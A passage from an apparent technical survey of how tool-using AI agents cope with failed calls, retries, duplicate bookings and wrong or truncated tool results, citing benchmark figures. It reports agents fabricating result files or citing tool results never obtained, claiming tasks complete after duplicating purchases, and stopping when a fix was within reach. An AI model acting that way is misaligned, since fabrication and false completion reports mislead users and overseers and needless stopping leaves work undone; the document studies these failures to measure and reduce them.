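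AgentRobustBench has no type for six of the incidents because all its runtime noise consists of error messages. One of the six is the traveller's change of dates, and the other five are results that arrive without an error message. The four components are broader than the 22 types, and a shortened hotel list would fit under the observation component.

Zhou and colleagues list eight further failures that either don't fit cleanly into a category or need a live test system. These include invented data, an outdated copy of a resource, and a tool that reports success without doing anything. The researchers file that last failure under reward, although it seems to combine a transition in which nothing happens with a false observation. Some of the others, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, are the model's own errors, not noise.

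AgentNoiseBench has no category for three incidents, all of which involve the registry or its schemas. ToolBench-X has no clear category for four. The most serious omission is the 212-euro fare, because output drift covers only cases where the underlying value is right. A single wrong number fits a ToolBench-X category only when another source contradicts it. For example, if `book_flight` later reports 260 euros, the case becomes a cross-source conflict. Tian and colleagues list AgentNoiseBench as covering output drift in their comparison table, but its erroneous outputs, such as three bags instead of one, are wrong facts rather than differences in form.

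The exact counts depend on which incidents one picks. A list of twelve confused users would have left ToolBench-X empty.

### Misleading descriptions: reward or observation?

An agent reads a tool's name and description in its prompt, so a misleading description looks like observation noise. Zhou and colleagues themselves describe the misleading information as visible inside the observation. Yet they classify making a description misleading as reward noise, and rewording it without changing its meaning as observation noise.

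Still, there are reasons to keep reward noise separate from observation noise. In several of the paper's examples, the user's message also changes to ask for "a cost-effective option" or the quickest method. Cost or speed then determines which tool is right, so a label about either is directly relevant to the reward. Observation noise also lowers accuracy by less than 5 points on average, compared with around 40 for reward noise, and a merged category would hide this difference.

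It is probably better to keep the group but rename it "misleading tool metadata", after what changes, and treat it as a special kind of observation noise. The term "reward" can then refer to cases where the definition of success changes. Liu and colleagues describe one such case, in which a simulator ignores fees and delays. It rewards a slow or expensive tool as highly as a fast, cheap one, although users in deployment have to pay the fees and wait. They put misleading tool names in the same group, but the names don't belong there under this use of the term.

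The types with abbreviated names are harder to categorise. In one example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the clean test accepts `country_info.capital`. The noisy version keeps that tool in the list, adds `cou_info.cap` and accepts only the new tool. Zhou and colleagues explain the resulting failure as a bias towards familiar names, since only the description identifies the right tool. But the stored answer has also changed, so a model can fail by repeating a call that was correct before. This literally changes the reward, and it's doubtful whether it should count as noise.

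### Malformed output: transition or observation?

In the formal model, a fault is transition noise if it changes what happens in the world, and observation noise if it changes only what the agent learns. For example, if a hotel search runs normally on the supplier's server but the reply breaks off on the way back, the fault is observation noise.

Zhou and colleagues place malformed output under transition, which is reasonable given how they simulate it. Their software intercepts the first call before it runs and returns a sentence stating that the response couldn't be parsed. The agent never sees any broken JSON, so the fault is effectively a failed call with an unusual error message. AgentNoiseBench instead gives the agent the incomplete data, and the agent has to notice what is missing. AgentRobustBench is less consistent in how it describes schema mismatch. Its overview of types describes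 a parameter that is no longer valid, which is an input problem, but the message sent to the agent reports extra or missing fields in the output.

Tian and colleagues model all five of their hazards as a change in the transition rule, but also write that the injected faults affect only the agent's observable interaction with the tools. Both statements can be true if the state includes the transcript, because any altered return then leads to a different next state. If the state includes only the outside world, such as seats and payments, a garbled reply to a successful call changes the observation but not the transition. Anyone comparing results across papers therefore needs to check how each one defines the state.

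The agent usually can't apply the test itself. The probability that it receives a given return after a call is

$$\Pr(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \sum_{s_{t+1}} \mathcal{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\mathcal{O}(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})$$

where the sum covers all possible next states, and each state includes the reply on its way to the agent. Different combinations of $\mathcal{P}$ and $\mathcal{O}$ can produce the same probability. Suppose 30 of 1,000 bookings end with the message "timed out". In 20 of them, the request never reached the airline, which is a transition fault. In the other 10, the airline issued the ticket and the confirmation got lost, which is an observation fault. The agent sees the same message 30 times, and if it always retries successfully, it buys 10 unwanted tickets.

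### Are users part of the environment?

ToolBench-X leaves users out, while AgentNoiseBench devotes half of its categories to them. AgentRobustBench includes typos and paraphrases, but its tasks are single-turn, so users can't change their minds later. In the formal model, users belong to the environment because the agent doesn't control them and their intent is part of the hidden state.

But a user, unlike a tool, also decides what counts as success. If the traveller writes, "Sorry, my meeting has moved, I now need to be there on the 10th", her message is clear and the task has changed, so the agent should start rebooking. If she merely mentions the 10th in a later message, without withdrawing the 9th, the objective is unclear and the agent should ask which date is right. AgentNoiseBench's "inconsistent instructions" could cover both cases, so anyone who uses that category should record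 whether the user announced the change.

Clear user requests can also lead to errors. Liu and colleagues take their main example from an earlier study of multilingual tool use, in which models often understood the request and chose the right tool but filled in its parameters in the user's language when the tool required English. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. Liu and colleagues count this as an observation gap because standard tests consist mostly of English requests. But the users wrote clearly and the tools worked as designed, so the errors came from the models. A sim-to-real gap is therefore broader than environmental noise, since it includes every relevant difference between training and use.

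### Properties that cut across the categories

The right response to an incident often depends on its category as well as whether the agent can see the fault, how long the fault lasts, whether there is a way to recover, and whether the tool call has side effects (lasting changes such as a purchase).

| Incident | Visible? | Duration | Recovery path | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Yes | A minute or so | Wait, then repeat the call | None |
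| Expired password for the airline's API | Yes | Until someone renews it | None for the agent, which has to tell the user | None |
| Booking that timed out but went through | Only the timeout | One call | Look up the booking before any retry | A ticket and a charge |
| List cut at 50 of 240 hotels | No | Every call | Request further pages, if the tool allows it | None |
| Fare of 212 instead of 260 euros | No | Until the stored price updates | Check the fare again before booking | None until the agent books |

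AgentRobustBench puts the rate limit, the expired password and the timed-out booking in its transition category, although each calls for a different response. Its scoring treats all three as temporary, so a model told that its credentials are invalid or expired gets full credit for repeating the correct call and none for giving up. A real agent with an expired password would keep failing if it repeated the call, and would do better to stop and tell the user.

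Visibility depends partly on the tool's design. If the hotel search returns a field such as `total: 240` along with its 50 results, an agent that reads the field can see that 190 hotels are missing. Without the field, the agent has only indirect evidence, such as the suspiciously round number of results.

Duration can matter as much as the type of fault. In a further experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model trained for tool use, Zhou and colleagues compared a single timeout with one that recurred on retries, up to three times. The share of tasks on which the model recovered fell from 47.7% to 14.6%, although the category and message were the same. Whether a fault counts as temporary also depends on the agent's deadline. A one-minute rate limit is temporary for an agent that can wait, but effectively permanent for one that has to answer a customer within ten seconds.

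Whether an agent can recover depends on the tools it has. It can correct the 212-euro fare only if a second tool or a later step shows the real price. AgentNoiseBench and ToolBench-X keep their tasks solvable, so they can't show whether an agent knows when to stop and report that a booking is impossible.

For a call with side effects, the log also needs a label recording whether the first attempt took effect. This label can be "unknown".

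### Choosing a scheme for the job

For debugging, ToolBench-X's categories are the most useful because they identify the component that needs repair. If the hotel search that lost its check-out date were labelled "erroneous output", an engineer would go to the hotel supplier, whose tool worked correctly. The label "invocation error" identifies the software between the model and the tool, where the fault is. The scheme needs extra categories for wrong values from a single source, results cut short, confusing tool lists and unclear users.

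Tests of complete conversations should start from AgentNoiseBench's division, since a test built on ToolBench-X alone would leave out users. They should also follow Tian and colleagues in writing down a recovery path for each fault, so that the examiner knows what a good response would be. The four cross-cutting properties can help turn one type of noise into several tests. For example, a timeout can occur once or on every call, and the booking behind it may or may not have gone through. Testing these four versions reveals much more about an agent than testing four wordings of the same error message.

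Sorting noise by POMDP component helps with training because it shows where developers have to insert the noise. Zhou and colleagues could create all 16 observation, action and reward types by editing stored training examples. The six transition types appear only after the model has made a call, so training on them requires a system that responds while the model is working. The robotics remedies are a less certain advantage. Engineers can vary a robot's mass or friction over a numerical range, but tool descriptions have no comparable scale, so developers have to choose by hand which variations to include.

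## Calls that fail: errors, rate limits and delays

A failed call returns no usable result, so the agent usually knows that something went wrong. The agent has more difficulty telling whether a retry would succeed and whether the first attempt changed anything, because the error message often omits one or both of these details.

### What each error means

HTTP status codes roughly divide failed calls by cause. Codes from 400 to 499 mean the server found a problem with the request or with the caller's right to make it. Codes from 500 to 599 mean the server failed to complete a request that may have been fine. The table applies these codes to the booking agent. The quoted texts for 401, 500 and the timeout come from the messages that Zhou and colleagues inject, and the one for 503 comes from *PALADIN* (2025), a method for training agents to recover from tool failures. The others are typical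 examples.

| Failure | What happened | What the agent may see | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401 | The server did not accept the login or key | "credentials are invalid or expired" | Log in again if a tool allows it, otherwise tell the user |
| 403 | The account has no right to issue tickets | "Forbidden" | Stop and name the missing permission |
| 429 | The caller has used up its allowance for the minute or the day | "Too Many Requests" | Wait, then repeat the call |
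| 500 | The airline's code crashed, perhaps halfway through | "Internal Server Error" | Retry a search; check before repeating a booking |
| 502 or 504 | A gateway got a bad reply, or none in time, from the system behind it | "Gateway Timeout" | As for 500 |
| 503 | The service is overloaded or under maintenance | "Service unavailable due to overload or maintenance" | Wait and retry, then try another tool |
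| Tool unavailable | The tool's server is offline or no longer offers the tool | "Unknown tool" | Fetch the tool list again, use another tool or tell the user |
| Connection refused | The request never reached the service | "Connection refused" | Retry a few times |
| Connection dropped | The link broke, possibly after the request arrived | "Connection reset" | Retry a search; check before repeating a booking |
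| Timeout | No reply came within the time limit | "Tool execution timed out" | As for a dropped connection |

A server that returns a 429 or 503 may include a `Retry-After` header that gives the wait time. Without one, the usual method is exponential backoff, which doubles the wait after each failure. Many systems also add a random delay, called jitter, so that agents rejected at the same moment don't all retry at once. *PALADIN* recommends giving up on a 500 error after three or four attempts.

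HTTP status codes indicate only roughly how long a fault will last. A 429 can mean that the account has exhausted its monthly quota, and a 500 can come from a bug that the same request will trigger every time.

### How agents respond to error messages

Models often fail to retry when they should. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave six open models 60 synthetic scenarios with read-only tools. When a temporary error arrived in the ordinary tool return, five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. When the researchers removed the failed exchange and restated the error in the user's message, the same five almost always acted correctly.

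This change had a serious side effect on the sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, which kept calling tools after errors that no retry could fix. Even with the added instruction "Do not call any tool again", it stopped in none of 60 cases. When a new user message followed the failed exchange, it stopped in 59 of 60. The position of an error in the conversation can therefore matter as much as its wording. A format that improves retries also needs a separate test of whether the model stops when retrying can't help.

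An agent that doesn't accept a refusal may also invent the data. Woo and colleagues had a coding agent fetch data from a service that denied access. Without added guidance, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B. In the remaining runs, it wrote a result file, which it must have fabricated. When software added a note that retrying would not help, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs after a single request. The percentages are imprecise because each model had only six tasks.

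Some error messages recommend a fix that the agent can't carry out. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) examined 150 widely used MCP servers. They found 128 messages about credentials, permissions or rate limits that included a next step. In 93 of them, an agent with only MCP tools could not take that step, such as running a terminal command or changing a configuration file.

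In a test of five OpenAI models that could act only through tools, the models recovered from an expired login in 82% of attempts when the error message gave just the cause, but in 45% when it also recommended a terminal command. The recovery rate of GPT-6 Astra, the largest model from the newest generation, fell from 75% to 6%. It usually left the repair to the user, although it had a login tool. Naming that tool in the message brought average recovery to 84%.

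After a rate-limit error, models recovered in only 6% of attempts when the message was "Wait before retrying." and in 88% when it named the call to repeat. They recovered in 59% of attempts after "Operation failed." but in only 5% after an accurate explanation of the limit. The models apparently treated a rate limit as a reason to stop, which is defensible for an agent without a clock or a way to wait. In this test the limit cleared immediately, so any repeated call succeeded. A real per-minute limit would reject a call repeated at once, so the 88% shows only that better wording gets a model to try again.

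Agents also retry badly. Zhou and colleagues classified 808 failed responses that a 3-billion-parameter model gave to injected errors. In 53% the model made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with a slightly altered argument, and in 47% it made no call, often suggesting that the user try again later. Altering a correct argument after a server error is a mistake, but suggesting that the user wait is sometimes reasonable.

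### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose each attempt fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. A task with $n$ calls and up to $r$ retries per call then gets through with probability

$$(1-p^{\,r+1})^n$$

If each call fails independently with probability $p = 0.1$, a 20-call task finishes without any failure only 12% of the time. Allowing one retry per call raises the completion rate to 82%, and allowing two raises it to 98%. Even with two retries allowed, each call takes only 1.11 attempts on average, or about 22 for the whole task.

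The calculation holds only if a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, which it isn't when the airline's system is down. If $c$ is the probability that a retry fails when the attempt before it failed, the completion rate becomes $(1-p\,c^{\,r})^n$. This gives the following results for 20 calls with two retries each.

| Chance that a retry also fails ($c$) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
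| 10% (independent failures) | 98% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 100% (lasting faults) | 12% |

These figures still assume that different calls in a task fail independently. If all 20 calls go to one service that is down throughout one task in ten, 90% of tasks finish without any retry, and the rest fail even with retries. The average failure rate is 10% in every case, so a team that knows only this average can't tell whether retries will help. It can, however, estimate $c$ from logs that record the attempt number.

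A long series of retries can fail too. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between language models, the software retried rate-limited model calls up to 10 times, waiting 2 seconds at first and at most 120 seconds. If the wait doubles each time, the full series takes about ten minutes. Agents failed to produce a valid decision in 20 cases across 950 games, all because sustained rate limiting exhausted the retries for one model, Qwen 3.6 Plus.

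Retries can also make an outage worse. If a software library makes four attempts per call and the agent calls the tool three times, an overloaded server receives 12 requests for one hotel search. Letting only one layer handle retries and limiting the total per task is safer. If the outage continues, the agent has to use another tool or report the problem. Agents find this difficult even when the task remains solvable. The twelve models tested by Tian and colleagues completed between 18% and 46% of tasks with execution failures.

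### Slow calls and time limits

A client timeout occurs when the software around the model stops waiting for a response. In a server timeout, a gateway stops waiting for the system behind it and usually returns a 504 error. In both cases, the server handling the request may continue to process it. If the client waits 30 seconds and the gateway waits 60, the agent never receives the gateway's error message.

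An agent may wait forever if its calls have no time limit. Zhou and colleagues cite a bug report about LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, in which the default setting `request_timeout=None` caused this. Their benchmark simulates the fault with a message that the call timed out "after the configured request timeout", but in the reported bug no timeout was configured, so there was no message. A model can respond to the simulated message, but it isn't running during a real hang, so only a time limit in the software can end the wait.

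Web research tools, like the coding tools in *TraceLab*, have a few very slow calls, which makes the limit hard to choose. In *SPORK* (2026), a study of ways to speed up agents, the median tool call on the web-research test BrowseComp took 1.19 seconds, but the 95th percentile was 70 seconds. A one-minute limit would therefore cut off at least 5% of calls. Rarer delays matter in long tasks as well. If 1% of calls are very slow, a 50-call task meets at least one of them 40% of the time:

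$$1-0.99^{50} \approx 0.40$$

Retries multiply the wait. With a 60-second timeout and two retries, the agent can spend three minutes on one call, plus the pauses between attempts. Retrying may be worthwhile if the first request landed on a busy machine, but if the query itself needs 90 seconds, every attempt will fail.

When each call needs the result of the one before it, the delays add up. The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that identify independent calls and run them at the same time. *SPORK* reports that only 15 to 25% of calls in two common tests could run in parallel with the call before them, which limits the gain. A parallel group also has to wait for its slowest call. If each call has a 1% chance of being very slow, about 10% of ten-call groups will be held up.

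An agent can work on another task while it waits, but it must remember which results are still missing. In *AsyncTool*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models two or three unrelated tasks at once and delayed the tool results. GPT-4.1 completed every task in 38% of the 712 combinations, GPT-5 in 31% and Llama-3.1-8B in 1%. Weaker models often made the next call before the result it depended on had arrived, and sometimes invented the missing value. In the Vienna booking, this would mean reserving a hotel before knowing which day the flight lands. Longer delays made the tasks harder. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

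Data can also become outdated during a wait. If the agent finds a 212-euro flight and the traveller approves it two hours later, the fare may have changed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) treats the need for a fresh call as depending on how much time has passed and how quickly the information changes. A stock price may need refreshing within seconds, while a list of United Nations members can remain valid for a year. Timestamps are apparently not enough, since agents given them still misjudged when to refresh data in TicToc, a test described in *AgentTime* (2026). For bookings, a more reliable safeguard is to include a maximum price in the call, so that the airline rejects the purchase if the fare exceeds it.

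### When a timed-out booking may have gone through

Looking up a timed-out booking before retrying doesn't always prevent a second purchase. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes three situations in which an agent would check the traveller's reservations and find nothing: the request has failed for good, it is still running, or the airline has issued the ticket but the lookup doesn't show it yet. The table adapts the paper's scoring to this booking and gives the final number of tickets.

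| Agent's action | Request failed for good | Still running | Ticket issued, lookup outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do nothing more | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An idempotency key is an identifier that the client sends with a request. The server stores the key with the request's outcome. If the same key arrives again, the server returns that outcome instead of buying another ticket. The server has to support this, and the protection lasts only as long as the server keeps the key. Liu and colleagues assume 24 hours in RetryBench.

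When a service doesn't accept keys, the usual substitute is to check whether the request went through before retrying. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how well this works in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services. When the request had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they generally checked first. When the request was still running and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs, because they checked too early, found nothing and sent it again.

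Li also proves that better checking can't solve this problem. If an agent always completes the booking within time $T$ when the first request is lost, it must send a second request by then. But the first request may only be delayed, taking effect after time $\delta$, while the lookup lags by $\lambda$. If $\delta > T + \lambda$, the agent sees the same evidence as if the first request had been lost, so it sends the second request and buys two tickets.

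Waiting helps only if the longest possible delay is known. When every late request took 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking got the correct result, with no duplicates, in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait succeeded in only 84% of runs. Letting the models attach keys to every request succeeded in 92%, and the average task took less than a minute of simulated time.

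Most of the remaining duplicates came from missing keys. Under this arrangement, the agents repeated 432 late requests with the original key, and none produced a duplicate. Where the first request had no key, 68% of 56 repeats produced one. In two other cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both retries produced duplicates.

The wording around a key can cause such mistakes. In *RetryBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in all 40 decisions when the prompt showed no other key. When the prompt also contained an invalid key, Luna reused the correct one in only 10 decisions if the invalid key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 if it was labelled "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra were correct every time. The researchers chose the phrases themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often such confusion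 happens in practice.

It is therefore better for software to create and store the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it by hashing the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a time period. The software should compute the key once and save it, because a retry in the next time period would otherwise get a different one. It also needs to distinguish a retry from a second purchase the traveller wants, since two identical requests in the same period would share a key.

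### What to leave to the model

Software is better suited than a model to setting time limits, counting attempts and waiting. In the *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), a test of financial research, the software handles rate limits with backoff, jitter and up to eight retries. But it returns invalid arguments to the model with a detailed explanation, because the model has to correct them.

Software should not automatically retry every error, however. When Li added software that retried timeouts, server errors and rate limits up to three times, the share of runs that completed the task without duplicates fell from 72% to 50%. Errors that clearly meant the request had not run, such as a 429, rarely led to duplicates. Software can safely repeat searches and calls protected by a key. For other bookings, it should retry only when it has evidence that the first attempt didn't run and won't run later.

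The software also needs to return the details of a failure. On the ToolMaze benchmark, Woo and colleagues compared a program that inferred the type of fault from the error text with one that was given the correct type. The second program's success rate was about 17 to 19 percentage points higher, though the two also presented their guidance differently. The first gave correct guidance for only 30% of the errors. A booking tool could prevent much of this guesswork by returning three fields with each failure: whether the request took effect, whether a retry is safe, and which tool can check the status.

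The model can then correct an argument, choose another airline, or ask the traveller whether a later arrival would do. If the status of a booking remains unknown, it should tell her before she buys another ticket. Agents currently do this poorly. Li found that they reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action.

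## Results that arrive malformed, incomplete or wrong

A defective result, unlike a failed call, looks like an answer, so the agent may use it without checking. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* distinguishes loud faults, which return an error flag or a parser's error message, from silent ones, which return neither. The paper applies these terms to calls that change on their way to a tool, but they also fit defective results. The table lists the loudest defects first.

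| Defect | How it arises | Possible cue | Check that recovers the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | The connection drops mid-reply, or a log line gets into the data | A parser rejects it | Repeat the search or request a smaller result |
| Renamed or nested field | The airline updates its software | `arrival_time` is gone and `arr_local` is new | Look up the new field, then test its value against the rest of the record |
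| Shifted unit | An update switches from euros to cents | A fare of 21200 | Compare with a known fare and convert |
| Shortened list | The tool returns one page at a time, or software cuts long text | A total, a next-page marker or a round number of results | Sort by price or fetch the other pages |
| Missing field | The supplier left it blank, or the tool omits empty fields | Other records have the field | Call a tool that gives full details |
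| Outdated value | The tool answers from a stored copy | An old time stamp, if there is one | Get a live price before paying |
| Wrong fact | Someone mistyped it, or the tool has a bug | Usually none | Ask an independent source |
| Conflicting sources | One source is outdated, incomplete or in another format | None unless the agent queries both | Convert both to the same form, then check which is current and complete |
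| Correct result in irrelevant text | The tool adds debugging output or similar records | The length of the return | Request only the fields needed |

### Broken JSON and changed formats

Invalid JSON is easy to detect because any parser rejects it. If the software passes it on anyway, the model can often still read it, which helps when only the closing bracket is missing but is risky when the text is cut off inside a value. A reply that ends at `"price": 21` may be a truncated fare of 212. It is safer for the software to parse every reply and repeat any search whose reply is invalid.

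Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, tested how altered tool returns affect the arguments of later calls. They collected 600 runs for each of four models, took the original arguments as correct, and then changed the returns in five ways. They broke the JSON, replaced field names with labels such as "Object_1", switched the names to either of two spelling conventions, or added "ID_" before identifiers. With GPT-4o-mini, broken JSON led to missing arguments in 9.5% of runs and to arguments that violated the tool's specification in 7.3%. The other four changes led to missing arguments in 5 to 6% of runs and to violations in 1 to 3%.

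Those lower rates may mostly reflect how much the model's arguments vary from run to run. GPT-4o-mini's arguments deviated from the task in 20% of runs when only the field names changed, to camel case (`arrivalTime`), but in 13.5% when the JSON was broken. The main results include no repeat runs with unaltered returns, so the effect of the changes is uncertain. The models are also old now.

An agent can usually guess what a renamed field means, but relying on the guess is not always safe. If it finds `arr_local` instead of `arrival_time`, it can guess that the field gives the arrival time in the destination's time zone. It can check this by adding the flight time to the departure time and allowing for the one-hour time difference between Lisbon and Vienna. Repeating the call won't help, because the update that renamed the field affects every call.

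A change of units is more dangerous because the result may still fit the schema. An agent can infer that no ordinary flight from Lisbon to Vienna costs 21,200 euros, but if the tool switches from euros to dollars, both numbers look plausible. The tool therefore has to return the currency along with the amount. Tian and colleagues found that models handle changes of form (output drift) better than the other faults in ToolBench-X, with an average accuracy of 58%.

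### Fifty flights out of 240

Suppose the traveller asks for the cheapest flight, and the search finds 240 but returns only 50. If the order is unrelated to price, every flight is equally likely to be among the 50, including the cheapest:

$$\Pr(\text{cheapest flight is visible}) = \frac{50}{240} \approx 0.21$$

In the other 79% of cases, the agent recommends the wrong flight even though it compares all the visible prices correctly. The returned results may contain no sign of the mistake. The recommendation also tends to look reasonable, since the cheapest of the 50 flights has an average price rank of $241/51 \approx 4.7$ among all 240.

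The harm depends on the question. If the traveller wants a direct flight under 150 euros and three of the 240 qualify, there is a 49% chance that none of them are among the 50 the agent sees, in which case it would wrongly tell her that no such flight exists. If it finds one, the answer is reliable. A count based on the visible flights is always wrong, but an average price may be quite accurate, as long as the order is unrelated to price.

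The agent should therefore find out how the tool sorts its results. If the cheapest flights come first, one page is enough. If "recommended" flights come first, the chance of seeing the cheapest on that page may be well below 21%, because a recommendation can depend on the seller's commission. When the tool can't sort by price, the agent needs all five pages, because after four pages, or 200 flights, there is still a 17% chance that it hasn't seen the cheapest.

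A tool may return only part of a list because it has a page size, and the software around the model may cut long returns. Xiong and colleagues ran their agents with a maximum observation length of 1,024 and advise developers to set this limit so that it doesn't cut content off abruptly. A cut inside a record can be detected because it leaves invalid JSON, but if the software cuts between records and closes the list, nothing shows that records are missing.

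The model can also cause a tool to return a shortened list. Xiong and colleagues found that models sometimes added arguments the user hadn't asked for, such as a limit on the number of results. This isn't environmental noise, because the tool did what the call requested.

Missing fields cause a similar problem within a single record. If a hotel's record has no `breakfast` field, the hotel may not serve breakfast, the supplier may have left the field blank, or the tool may omit every field whose value is "no". An agent that treats every missing field as "no" will reject suitable hotels. The agent should look up the details or tell the user that the information is missing.

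Wang and colleagues found that incomplete tool results did relatively little harm, and they suggest that agents can partly fill in what is missing. Their tests keep every task solvable, so this finding may not hold when a result permanently omits the one value the user needs.

### Outdated and wrong values

An outdated value, such as an old fare, was once correct, so it passes checks of format and plausibility. Many tools store recent answers to save time, so a second call may return the same old fare. Two matching answers are therefore weak evidence that the fare is current. The agent needs to check the live price, for example by getting a quote from the booking system.

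A model's memory can also be outdated, so a correct new price may conflict with it. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) contains 1,000 single-question tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the simulated tool returns a value that differs from what the model probably learned in training. These tasks test which value the model uses. For example, the tool might return a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180. An answer of $180 would show that the model had ignored the tool's result. The other 250 tasks need no tool and test whether models call one anyway.

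Each answer's final label was the majority vote of a rule-based program and two language models. The table gives results for five of the 19 models in the main comparison, as percentages of the 750 tasks.

| Model | Made no valid call | Used the result | Ignored the result | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8 | 86.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6 | 79.3 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
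| GPT-5.4-Mini | 14.2 | 79.1 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2 | 62.6 | 11.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 47.3 | 30.4 | 1.6 |

The 19 models used the result correctly in 75% of tasks on average. Most failed mainly by not calling the tool, and rarely ignored a result once they had it. Llama-3.1-8B ignored the result in 30% of the tasks that required a tool, yet called one on 98% of the questions that didn't. Models ignored results most often in finance. Soni suggests that familiar share prices may compete with the tool's result, but cautions that the choice of test values could also explain the difference.

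The test rewards models for trusting tool results. Its finance prompt says that the tool return is "ground truth", even if it surprises the model or contradicts its memory. An agent that always followed this rule would quote the wrong 212-euro fare. The prompt does allow a model to report a value and then add that it seems odd, which is a sensible rule for deployed agents too.

Invented details are rare in the table, but agents can invent an entire result. Two models that Soni left out of the main comparison, glm-4-9b and Mistral-7B, never made a valid call, although a parsing fault may have blocked some of Mistral's. In several cases they still cited a tool and gave plausible values. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found that agents reported results without any call in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The main cause was that the test software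 accepted a tool call and a final answer in the same message, then ended the run without making the call. Developers can prevent this by rejecting any final answer sent with a call.

### Sources that disagree

If the airline gives an arrival time of 22:40 and the airport gives 23:40, the agent can at least detect a problem. The one-hour difference suggests one source uses Lisbon time, so the agent should convert both times to the same time zone before looking for an error. If they still disagree, it should check which source is newer. Some sources also have more authority. For example, the airline's booking system determines what the traveller pays, whatever a comparison site shows.

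Choosing the answer that most sources give is unreliable because sources often share their data. Three travel sites that copy the same outdated list of fares are effectively one source, but a majority vote would select their fare over the airline's.

The twelve models in ToolBench-X solved about 32% of tasks with conflicting sources. To find out why agents failed, Tian and colleagues gave five models a second attempt at tasks they had failed, along with a short note describing the fault but not the answer. Overall accuracy rose by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, recovering roughly 60 to 80% of the accuracy lost to the faults. Ten extra rounds without a note added 3.5 to 11.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini reached 84% with notes and 52% without them.

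These results cover all five kinds of fault, so the gain for conflicting sources alone may differ. The notes also went only to agents that had already failed, and nobody tells a deployed agent that it has failed. Still, the comparison is good evidence that the models could carry out many of the necessary checks but didn't identify which one was needed.

### Correct results among irrelevant text

A result can contain the right answer and still mislead the agent. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on problems from eleven datasets, accompanied by unhelpful text. The added text was a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", which a language model had written to resemble the question. Each version had 2,766 examples. The table gives three models' scores on retail tasks from TauBench, a simulated customer-service test.

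| Model | No added text | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 63.9 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 26.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.8 | 56.9 | 32.2 | 25.4 |

The paper's summary reports a fall of up to 80%. This figure comes from an 8-billion-parameter model and uses the harmonic mean of the eleven scores, which drops sharply when a single score approaches zero. That model's retail score fell from 10.2 to 0.8, while the ordinary average of its scores fell by about 45%. Gemini-2.5-Pro's harmonic mean fell by 38%.

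The added text's similarity to the question seems to matter more than its length. Lee and colleagues found that models reasoned for longer and answered less accurately as the text became more similar to the question, whereas longer text didn't lead to longer reasoning. This may explain why Wang and colleagues found redundant tool output relatively harmless, since log numbers don't resemble an answer the way last month's fare for the same flight does. The comparison is indirect, however, because Lee and colleagues placed the text next to the problem and not inside tool returns.

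Lee and colleagues also tested models in an agent loop with tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The agent did better than the model alone on clean problems but worse on problems with added irrelevant text. They suggest that the agent treats this text as evidence, carries it into later steps and then searches for more of it.

*Less Is More* (2026), a study of chatbots that answer questions about program code, found a similar pattern. Its agent would choose a tool that returned a large, partly relevant set of results and then reason wrongly about them. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the agent got the expected result in 25.0% of tasks, compared with 58.3% for a set-up that left less to the model. The agent also got stuck in exploratory loops and sometimes misreported correct results, so large result sets explain only part of the gap.

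Asking a model to clean up the text does not reliably help. Lee and colleagues tried three methods of this general kind, which rewrite prompts or organise the context, and found little improvement. The methods rely on language models, which the irrelevant text can also mislead, and they sometimes discarded information the task needed. A tool that returns only the requested fields avoids that problem, but the paper doesn't test this.

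### How bad values spread through a chain

A faulty tool result can lead an agent to make a faulty next call. From runs of an open tool-using model, Xiong and colleagues derived five kinds of faulty arguments: missing ones, unrequested ones, invented parameter names, values that violate the specification, and valid values that don't fit the task. The last kind is the hardest to catch. In one of their examples, the user asks about Australia, but the agent sets the region to "US", and the tool accepts the value and returns a correct answer for the US.

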